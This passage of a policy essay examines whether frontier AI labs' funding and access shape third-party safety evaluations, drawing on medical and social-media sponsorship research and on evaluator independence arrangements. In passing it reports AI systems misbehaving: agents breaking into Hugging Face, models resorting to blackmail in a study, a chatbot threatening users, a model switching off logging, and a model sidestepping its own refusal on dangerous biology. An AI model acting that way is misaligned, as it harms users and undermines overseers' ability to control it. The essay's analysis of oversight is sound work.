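The companies accept much of this argument. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum explains that outsiders who repeat a company's test often find errors in how the company ran it, or find that small changes in a prompt alter the result. Repeating a test properly may require a near-identical model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing power. Even then, the model's answers will vary from run to run.

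Even so, companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities and risks. Companies ran 68 per cent of these evaluations internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, and some of them had funding from a developer they were helping to evaluate. These figures cover only the number of tests, so they don't show whether outsiders find more problems per test than staff do.

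### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The claim that companies act has the least public evidence. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, tested it directly. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

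Most of these findings did not need a repair. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for each company's response. They counted a response as adequate only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is partly a matter of judgement. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent) had no adequate response. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

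The study covers only public evidence, so it probably understates how often companies respond. A company that repaired a fault quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the person who prompted it, would look the same as a company that did nothing. Let *r* be the share of findings that companies act on, and *v* the share of those actions that they publicly credit. The study measures the product:

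rv = 0.14.

Companies act on 28 per cent of findings if they credit half of their repairs, and on 70 per cent if they credit one in five. The public figures are also compatible with companies acting on every finding and crediting only 14 per cent of them. That seems unlikely, because a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to advertise its repairs. But advertising a repair also means admitting the fault, and might describe the flaw to attackers.

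Public credit can overstate an outsider's influence too, since a company may thank someone for a repair it had already begun. The sample also leaves out faults that evaluators reported privately and never published, which may include many that companies fixed before release. Because the headline figures combine evaluations with and without company support, they don't show whether companies respond more readily to evaluators they support.

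In documented cases, Anthropic has changed its practice after outside work that it supported. It built a fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks into the safeguards on its more dangerous models. The Belfer researchers would not have counted this, because the fellow invented a defence rather than reporting a fault. Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have had more modest effects. METR (2026) reviewed versions of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic therefore revised the report within three weeks, but the dates alone don't show how many of the changes METR prompted. Correcting a report makes a company's claims more accurate, but it makes the model safer only if the company also changes what it does.

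### Whether the results reach everyone

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was developing AI reached people who would never read an evaluation. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

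The public got the conclusion without most of the evidence, which Anthropic had removed. The terms for evaluators testing GPT-5 show why this problem may be common. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and the final release candidates. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before release, but not to publish tests they ran independently on the released version. They were therefore free to publish roughly what any customer could have discovered, but needed permission to publish what they had learned through OpenAI's support. OpenAI did let METR publish a full report, so the restriction mattered less in that case than it might have.

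### What would have happened anyway

A benefit to the public is not necessarily a benefit of company support, because another funder might have made the same work possible. Additionality is the part of the work that nobody would have done without the support. It depends heavily on whether a project needed access or only money:

| Work | What the company supplied | What outsiders could have done with philanthropic or public money alone |
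|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed | Internal data and interviews | Measured released models, without separating AI assistance from extra computing |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Non-public material | Criticised the published argument, but probably missed the miscounted answer |
| A fellow's defence against jailbreaks | Stipend, computing and mentoring | Probably invented the method, but not built it into Claude |
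| About 12 Alignment Project grants | Cash from OpenAI | All of it |
| METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models | No involvement | All of it, as METR did |

Cash is the easiest kind of support to replace. OpenAI's contribution surely let the Alignment Project fund more research, but some of those researchers might have found money elsewhere. If OpenAI's money paid for 12 projects and other funders would have supported four of them, OpenAI's money added eight projects. If the institute funded proposals in order of merit, the additional projects were the funded ones that reviewers rated lowest.

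Coefficient is a large enough philanthropy to have replaced OpenAI's whole contribution, but it might not have done so. The institute turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, either because money was still short or because the reviewers found those proposals too weak. OpenAI's contribution clearly led to more funded research only if money was short.

An ordinary grant cannot buy access to a company's internal records. METR's donors paid for the assessment of Anthropic's speed, and Anthropic supplied the information. METR needed both to do the work, so the donors and Anthropic can each truthfully claim that the assessment depended on them. But anyone who credited each with the whole benefit and added the two together would count it twice.

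A government could legally require companies to admit evaluators rather than rely on their goodwill. The European Union has taken a step in this direction, although Charnock and colleagues note that its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Voluntary access adds little compared with a strong law, but it adds a great deal compared with no access, which was the realistic alternative for most of the internal questions that METR has studied.

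### When it helps to tell the company first

The public benefits when a company learns early of faults in a model, or mistakes in the tests themselves, through research it funds and fixes them before releasing the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewing a company's methods early, while the company can still change them.

After release, the value of early notice depends on whether the company uses the time. Suppose that publishing a flaw immediately would cause 10 units of harm while the company repaired it. Suppose also that each month of secrecy costs the public one unit, because customers go on relying on a faulty model. An evaluator considers giving the company two months' notice. If the company repairs the flaw in that time, the public loses only two units. If it does nothing, the public loses 12, two from the wait and 10 after publication. With a probability *r* of a repair,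 the expected loss is

2 + 10(1 − r).

This is less than 10 only if *r* is above 20 per cent. In the Belfer study, 14 per cent of findings had a documented response, which would be too low. If companies document only half their repairs, the true figure would be 28 per cent, which would be enough. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that the argument for early notice can depend on repairs that companies never document. An evaluator can make a repair more likely by setting the publication date in advance, so that the company knows the flaw will become public whether or not it acts.

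When there is nothing to repair, as with METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, giving a laboratory early notice only delays disclosure. A few days to correct factual errors would still have been reasonable.

### What researchers think of the support

Many of the researchers who criticise access programmes want more access, which suggests that they value it. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research nonprofits, argue that evaluations are less rigorous when evaluators have too little access, information and time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

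Von Arx was criticising OpenAI's new programme for embedded assessors. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become assessors. Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, explained that its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. This rule might well deter employees from raising safety concerns with the assessors.

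OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. That may turn out to be true, but OpenAI had already received publicity for a much broader promise.

Other critics worry more about closeness than about restrictions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. But he also warned that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two points are hard to reconcile in practice, because talking to staff informs evaluators but is also likely to make them sympathetic.

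The most cynical view is that support mainly serves a company's reputation. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. If so, the company can get credit for inviting inspection while keeping the power to end it. The low rate of documented repairs is consistent with this view. Anthropic's treatment of METR fits it less well, since METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate in May and had deeper access by August. Anthropic may have calculated that praise from a tough critic would help its reputation more than praise from a friendly one. But it would then have to let the critic find fault in public, which is much of what the public wants from an outside evaluator.

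## Whether sponsorship changes findings

METR has criticised Anthropic in public while depending on its cooperation, but one evaluator's record doesn't show whether support generally changes what researchers report. Medical researchers have studied this question by comparing sponsored and unsponsored trials. They look for a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than unsponsored ones do. Nestle (2026), a critic of food-industry research, credits the term to Sheldon Krimsky.

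### The evidence from medicine

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who sponsored them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

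| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

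The risk ratio is the proportion of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the same proportion among other studies. If 50 of every 100 independent trials find that a drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. The extra 14 make up about one in five of the favourable sponsored results, which is a real but modest effect. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, describes sponsored studies as "about 30 times more likely" to report that a drug works. This must be a slip for about 30 per cent, because it refers to the same Cochrane analysis.

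The result on harms is the most relevant to AI safety and also the least certain. It comes from four papers, and the confidence interval ranges from sponsored studies favouring the sponsor a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often. Cochrane rated this evidence as very low quality.

The reviewers also looked for the source of the bias. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they kept track of those patients, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks of a study's methods can't explain the bias, but they did not establish its cause.

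One innocent explanation, which *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* relays from an earlier review, is that companies may pay for trials of drugs they already believe to be better. If they judge their own drugs well, sponsored trials will produce more favourable results even when every trial is accurate. But this can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. If 90 per cent of independent studies drew conclusions that fitted their results, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that only about 75 per cent of sponsored studies did.

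*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that spin, which presents results as better than they are, was about equally common regardless of who funded the study. The risk ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34, so a moderate difference remains possible. The evidence that sponsored results are more favourable is therefore stronger than the evidence that sponsored authors exaggerate them.

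The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. However, public funders might have chosen to share the cost of trials with less certain outcomes, and highly cited trials may not resemble the rest.

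### How results can change without interference

The simplest way a sponsor can affect what a field reports is by choosing which questions to fund, which doesn't require anyone to change what they write. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 articles on industries including tobacco, food, mining and drugs. Nineteen of the articles showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for example, study whole diets less than single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise.

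Seven more articles used internal company documents, which are much better evidence of intent. The documents showed that companies had strategies to build research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The last ten articles explored researchers' experiences. Industry money was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial work, and researchers who accepted it were more likely to think companies should shape research agendas.

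Accurate studies can still mislead when a sponsor has chosen all the questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a related study of food-industry projects by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40 per cent concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent highly processed food. Each exercise study could be right, but someone who read them all might underestimate the importance of diet. Lisa Bero, a co-author of both the Cochrane and Fabbri reviews, gave the National Academies workshop an example from tobacco. Five tobacco companies funded an indoor-air research centre whose peer-reviewed projects examined such things as carpet fumes and office plants, but none focused on second-hand smoke.

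The choice of comparison also matters. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than a competitor's. Similarly, the imagined university group might accurately report that a new version of Claude switches off the logging software half as often as the old one, without testing a competitor's model that almost never does it.

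Companies can also decide which results to publish. Bero described 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. In some published studies, the sponsor had replaced the planned main outcome with one that gave a statistically significant result. In AI, Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. In this case, though, Microsoft withheld its own knowledge rather than suppressing outside research it had sponsored.

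Self-censorship is the hardest of these routes to document. A researcher who leaves out a criticism to keep a sponsor's goodwill may not tell anyone, or even notice. METR was unusual in disclosing that it had dropped some weakly supported criticisms. Statements in published papers are a poor guide to a sponsor's influence. Bero and her colleagues contacted the lead academic investigators of 200 industry-funded drug trials whose papers said the sponsor had no role in design or conduct. Of those who answered, 92 per cent said the sponsor had been involved in the design, and 73 per cent in the analysis. These answers concern direct involvement, so they don't show how often researchers censor themselves.

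Finally, a company can fund researchers who already tend to reach conclusions it likes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Its example is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies supported scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. The funding made many of those scientists prominent.

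Suppose 50 researchers use a method that finds a product safe 70 per cent of the time, and another 50 use a method that finds it safe 30 per cent of the time. A company funds 40 from the first group and ten from the second. The funded researchers will find the product safe in 62 per cent of their studies, and the unfunded ones in 38 per cent. That gap is larger than the one Cochrane found, although no researcher has changed their views or method. If the money also lets funded researchers publish twice as much as the others, 54 per cent of all published studies will call the product safe, instead of 50 per cent.

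### When the company also holds the data

Social media companies are the closest parallel to frontier laboratories because they control both money and data. Researchers who want to know how Facebook's ranking of posts affects people usually need Facebook's help, whereas a hospital can test a drug on its own patients once the drug is on sale.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that control over data lets companies influence research even when they share it. In the Social Science One programme, researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After producing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Nothing indicates that this was deliberate, but the researchers couldn't check the data against another source. A company can also make independent work expensive or legally risky. X told some researchers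 to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

The 2025 article argues from examples and doesn't measure how often such things happen. It does include a rough sign of poor disclosure. Meta had publicly listed more than a thousand people who received its research awards or fellowships, while only 472 independent academic publications acknowledged its money. But the first figure counts people and the second counts papers, and some recipients may not have published anything from their award.

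The same four researchers followed it with a much better count. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed any link to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

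A paper falls in the 49 per cent if even one author has a tie to the companies, and the most common tie was a past collaboration, not money. Only 21 per cent of authors had ties. If they were spread at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one of them (1 − 0.79^3 ≈ 0.51), so the 49 per cent figure doesn't mean that half the field works with the companies. The researchers probably missed a lot of funding, though. When they checked journal editors' CVs, they found only 14 per cent of the editors' company-funded years in the public sources they had used for authors.

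Editors with industry ties also handled 35 per cent of the papers that had academic editors, and about 30 per cent of the reviewers who agreed to be named had ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar and estimated that industry had some link to the writing or assessment of 80 per cent of the papers. That estimate is less certain than the count of authors with ties, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

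One study found that papers with industry ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. But the study can't show whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people who already had them. It also compared topics, so it doesn't show whether researchers with industry ties reached findings more favourable to companies than other researchers did on the same question.

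### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of a technology company sharing control of research is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 others to work with Meta's researchers. The company, then called Facebook, announced that it would not pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions (Facebook, 2020). It could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it had no veto. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and report on it publicly.

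The academics proposed the questions and designs. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the text. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only changes that needed no new engineering. That restriction, which Meta might call logistical, kept the academics from testing some ways of improving its product.

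Meta paid for the studies and held the raw data. The academics had turned down temporary jobs at the company to protect their independence, so they couldn't see individual users' records. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have had network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

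The order of publication also favoured Meta. Its researchers recommended that the project first finish the experiments they privately expected to show the smallest effects, and the first headlines in July 2023 largely cleared Facebook of causing polarisation. There were good scientific reasons for this order, since these experiments were the quickest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal. But an early result can shape public opinion for years. Another paper from the project, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, did not appear until May 2026, more than five years after the election.

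Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy. He still advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission". He wrote in *Science* that this "is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Tucker was more hopeful, saying the findings showed how valuable it is for platforms to give outsiders data. The two views are compatible, because the academics learned things they could not have learned alone, but Meta decided how much they could learn.

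Critics have since questioned the findings themselves. During the election Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and at least one of the published experiments did not mention them. That experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed posts in chronological order. Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy posts normally make up 6 per cent of the usual feed and 5 per cent of the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced the first figure to 4 per cent and left the second unchanged, the usual feed would appear to contain a smaller share of untrustworthy posts, when it normally contains a larger one. The problem is serious because a company can change the thing under study while outsiders measure it.

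In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, project members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree with critics that companies have too much power over data, but deny that Meta controlled how the project classified its variables. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that research becomes hard to replicate when it relies on a platform's own categories.

A less convincing complaint, from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, is that *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter statistical standard than Meta had used in its own research on the benefits of Facebook. The researchers paid some users to leave Facebook for six weeks and others for one, and found that the longer break may have reduced support for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, which would ordinarily count as significant, but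 it rose to 0.076 after they corrected for the many outcomes they had tested, above their limit of 0.05. Allcott and colleagues had registered that limit before the experiment's main results came in, and they reported the possible effect on Trump's vote in their abstract. The inconsistency is therefore a better reason to doubt Meta's earlier research than to doubt this experiment.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety

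The sponsor of a drug trial wants to find that the drug works and does little harm, and a researcher's career usually benefits from that result too. But in AI safety, researchers gain standing by finding faults. A doctoral student who discovers that a model deceives its users has a paper that people will read, while one who finds that the model behaved well may struggle to publish. This could bias the published record against AI companies, whoever funds the research.

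Some sponsors also want outsiders to find faults. A laboratory would rather hear about a jailbreak from a grantee than from a criminal, and a reputation for openness helps a company that markets itself as careful. Alarming results may even help market a model by showing how capable it is. Anthropic's fellows published the study in which models from several companies, including Anthropic's own, resorted to blackmail. Anyone who simply assumed that sponsored research would flatter the sponsor would have been wrong in that case.

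But a laboratory's interest in bad news probably depends on how much the news would harm it. A laboratory can fix a jailbreak and take credit for the fix, but it has much less to gain from evidence that its safeguards can't work or that it made a misleading public statement about risk. The funding effect should therefore be weakest in research that looks for fixable faults and stronger in research on overall risk or company conduct. Safety research should most resemble medical research when it tests a new safeguard, because both the sponsor and the inventor want the safeguard to work. These are inferences from incentives, and none of the studies from medicine or social media can confirm them.

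The social media parallel is closest where researchers depend on a laboratory for access. Independent researchers can repeat much of the sponsored work on released models, but not work on unreleased models or a laboratory's internal use of AI. Evaluators who study these are in much the same position as the academics who worked with Meta. They may report honestly on what they see and still not know what to ask for. A laboratory could also change a model's safeguards during a study, as Meta changed its feed.

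There may be no test of AI safety findings comparable to Cochrane's in medicine. The bibliometric studies of AI count papers, citations and financial ties, which can't show whether a result favours a sponsor. A proper test would need people who didn't know how each study was funded to judge how favourable its findings were to the company concerned. If half of the studies without company support were favourable, the test would need about 210 studies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in medicine. The Belfer Center's collection of 449 evaluation reports would be just large enough if it were split almost equally between supported and unsupported work.

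Comparing supported with unsupported researchers can mislead, because they may study different models and risks. A better design would compare how researchers with different sponsors judge the same two models. Suppose groups that Anthropic supports report serious faults in 30 per cent of their tests of Claude and 40 per cent of their tests of ChatGPT, while groups that OpenAI supports report them in 36 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for ChatGPT. The first set finds ChatGPT worse by ten percentage points, and the second finds it better by two. A real difference between the models would appear equally in both sets, so if the groups had run similar tests, the 12-point disagreement would suggest that at least one set favoured its sponsor. The groups would need funding or access beyond their sponsor's API credits, which would not cover the competitor's model. This design would also miss any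 bias that all supported researchers share, such as a reluctance to conclude that the whole industry is moving too fast.

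## What independence requires, and the arrangements meant to protect it

Nobody has measured whether laboratory support biases safety findings, so for now readers have to judge a supported study partly by the arrangements behind it. People use "independent" in four senses, and an evaluator can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Researchers have financial independence if a company could stop supporting them tomorrow without endangering their jobs or their next project. They have operational independence if they can choose their questions and methods and finish the study without the company's continuing consent. They have editorial independence if they decide what to publish, when, and in what words. They have perceived independence if well-informed outsiders would trust them to report a finding the company disliked.

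Suppose the imagined university group uses a public grant to study an unreleased Claude model that Anthropic has lent it for four weeks. The group is financially independent, but Anthropic can end the study by taking the model back. If Anthropic can also veto the paper, the group has lost its editorial independence. If the professor is married to an Anthropic manager, readers may doubt a favourable result even if the couple have never discussed the study.

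METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test for perceived independence, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. METR's staff list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the list would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

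This works better than a list of forbidden ties because it weighs each tie by how much it matters. An internship 15 years ago probably wouldn't change a reader's trust, while a pending job offer from the company under assessment would probably reduce it. But METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and after years among AI researchers they may consider a friendship normal when a stranger would find it disqualifying. METR could instead run a small experiment, giving some readers the report alone and others the report with the full list of conflicts, then comparing how much the two groups trust it.

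### METR and SecureBio

METR says its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with a small income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier laboratories make or direct. The ban on employees' donations will matter more as Anthropic's staff become free to give away their shares. Without the ban, METR could come to depend on Anthropic's success even if the company never gave it a grant.

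The exception is free use of the companies' models. METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and sell model use. Free tokens for testing an unreleased model hardly add to METR's dependence, because it would need the company's permission even if it paid. But METR would otherwise have to buy its engineering tools, so a company that withdrew free tokens for engineering would leave a gap in METR's budget. METR's funding page doesn't give the tokens' value, so outsiders can't estimate the size of that gap.

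METR has less operational independence. It lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers, including every report on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American laboratory. The three it produced alone all concerned DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR may have preferred partnerships because they gave it earlier or deeper access. Its editorial independence has varied with each agreement, and Anthropic has held a veto over some but not all of its work.

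SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, accepts money that METR would refuse and tries to limit the effects. Its Detection division looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, and its AI division tests whether models could help people do dangerous biology. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million, more than twice what OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. Because the AI division evaluates OpenAI's models, it might soften its criticism to protect Detection's next grant.

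SecureBio gave the divisions separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and the AI division published its principles and a conflict-of-interest policy. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor its foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models. The foundation reviewed SecureBio's policies to make sure its money would not influence the evaluators. However, the foundation is closely tied to OpenAI, since its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company and their boards are almost identical.

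The arrangement was tested in April 2026, when SecureBio's AI division evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months and was still waiting for an answer. The division's leaders knew about the application but published a serious criticism anyway. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question, then answered a closely related one in a way that a user could easily adapt. The foundation later awarded the grant. This is good evidence that the separation held once, although a fault in a safeguard is the kind of criticism a company can accept most easily, because it can fix the fault.

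The separation does not cover money paid directly to the evaluators. Developers typically pay for SecureBio's evaluations of their models, and OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 evaluation. SecureBio also has funding from Anthropic employees and evaluates Anthropic's models. A SecureBio employee who worked on the OpenAI grant has promised to object publicly, and resign if necessary, if anyone uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI division. The same employee thought a gradual drift towards generosity was more likely than an explicit demand. A threat to resign is a poor defence against drift, because there may never be an obvious moment to carry it out.

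METR's approach is easier for outsiders to check, since a single payment from a laboratory would break the rule. But applying the same rule to all of SecureBio would have cost it $17.2 million in funding for outbreak detection, which is unrelated to evaluating OpenAI. Splitting SecureBio into two legally separate organisations would have protected the evaluators better, but only if they also stopped taking evaluation fees.

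### Pooled money and a paid consultancy

The Alignment Project protects researchers by having the British government's AI Security Institute choose the grants. A university group can criticise OpenAI without worrying that OpenAI will reject its next application, and it can propose a question that OpenAI would not have picked. The institute faces the pressure instead, because it would have to replace about a fifth of the project's money if OpenAI withdrew, and it needs the laboratories' consent to test their models before release. Grantees still need a company's permission to study its unreleased models.

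Pooling the money protects the AI Safety Fund's grantees from any one of its four company donors, but much less from interests the companies share. The Meridian Institute used to act as an intermediary between the donors and the researchers, but since June 2025 the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has run the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", but it does not explain on the fund's page who decides what is urgent or who chooses the grantees. In earlier funding calls, the fund promised not to penalise critics of its backers. Even so, a reasonable outsider might well trust the results less after learning that the industry's association manages the industry's money.

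Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, though Anthropic's share may not all go to Accenture as fees.

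Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better but pointed out that neither exists yet. Accenture was also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it evaluates a company that pays it and whose product its staff rely on.

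Accenture has some financial independence because a very large consultancy could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small nonprofit could. The managers responsible for the contract may be less independent, since their bonuses and promotions could depend on keeping it. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but in many countries the law limits what else they may sell to the same client. No such rules apply to embedded evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that there are no standards for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, set out a month later, exclude those that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, so whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much business counts as dependence.

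### The AI Evaluator Forum and its critics

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a group of evaluation organisations published a stricter standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 100 people had signed at publication, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. They are not owned or governed by frontier companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
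2. Companies admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests, and only for a limited time.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the funding continues even when they reach such conclusions.
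5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to break the first condition, since Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, which counts as significant commercial business. Anthropic does better on the second, because it also works with METR and SecureBio and is talking to other organisations. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can't credibly promise to keep paying one it has come to dislike unless someone else controls the money.

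The letter's signatories include people from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI, whose organisations could gain influence and work if companies adopted its terms. Bak-Coleman, one of the researchers who counted industry ties in social media research, asked in November 2026 whether such organisations are independent enough to set the terms. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that those charities create or support evaluation organisations, and that staff move among all three. The chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the forum, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

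Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same chain in the oil industry, with investors in BP and Shell funding a charity that funds the people who inspect them. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this reply doesn't address the problem, because the public has to decide whether it can trust the whole structure, whatever the motives of the people in it. Stan makes a related objection about money from AI shares, calling outside scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

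The map of relationships doesn't show that any of them changed a finding, and it treats very different ties alike. A donor who holds Anthropic shares and gives to a fund that gives to METR has much less influence over an evaluator than a manager at Anthropic who might offer that evaluator a job. A young field will always have some overlap, because many of the people who can test frontier models learned how at a laboratory. But Bak-Coleman is right that METR's test is about trust, and that readers can lose trust without proof of bias. As he quotes it, the test covers conflicts of interest among the staff who work on an assessment, so an organisation that applied it only to them could overlook its donors.

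### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

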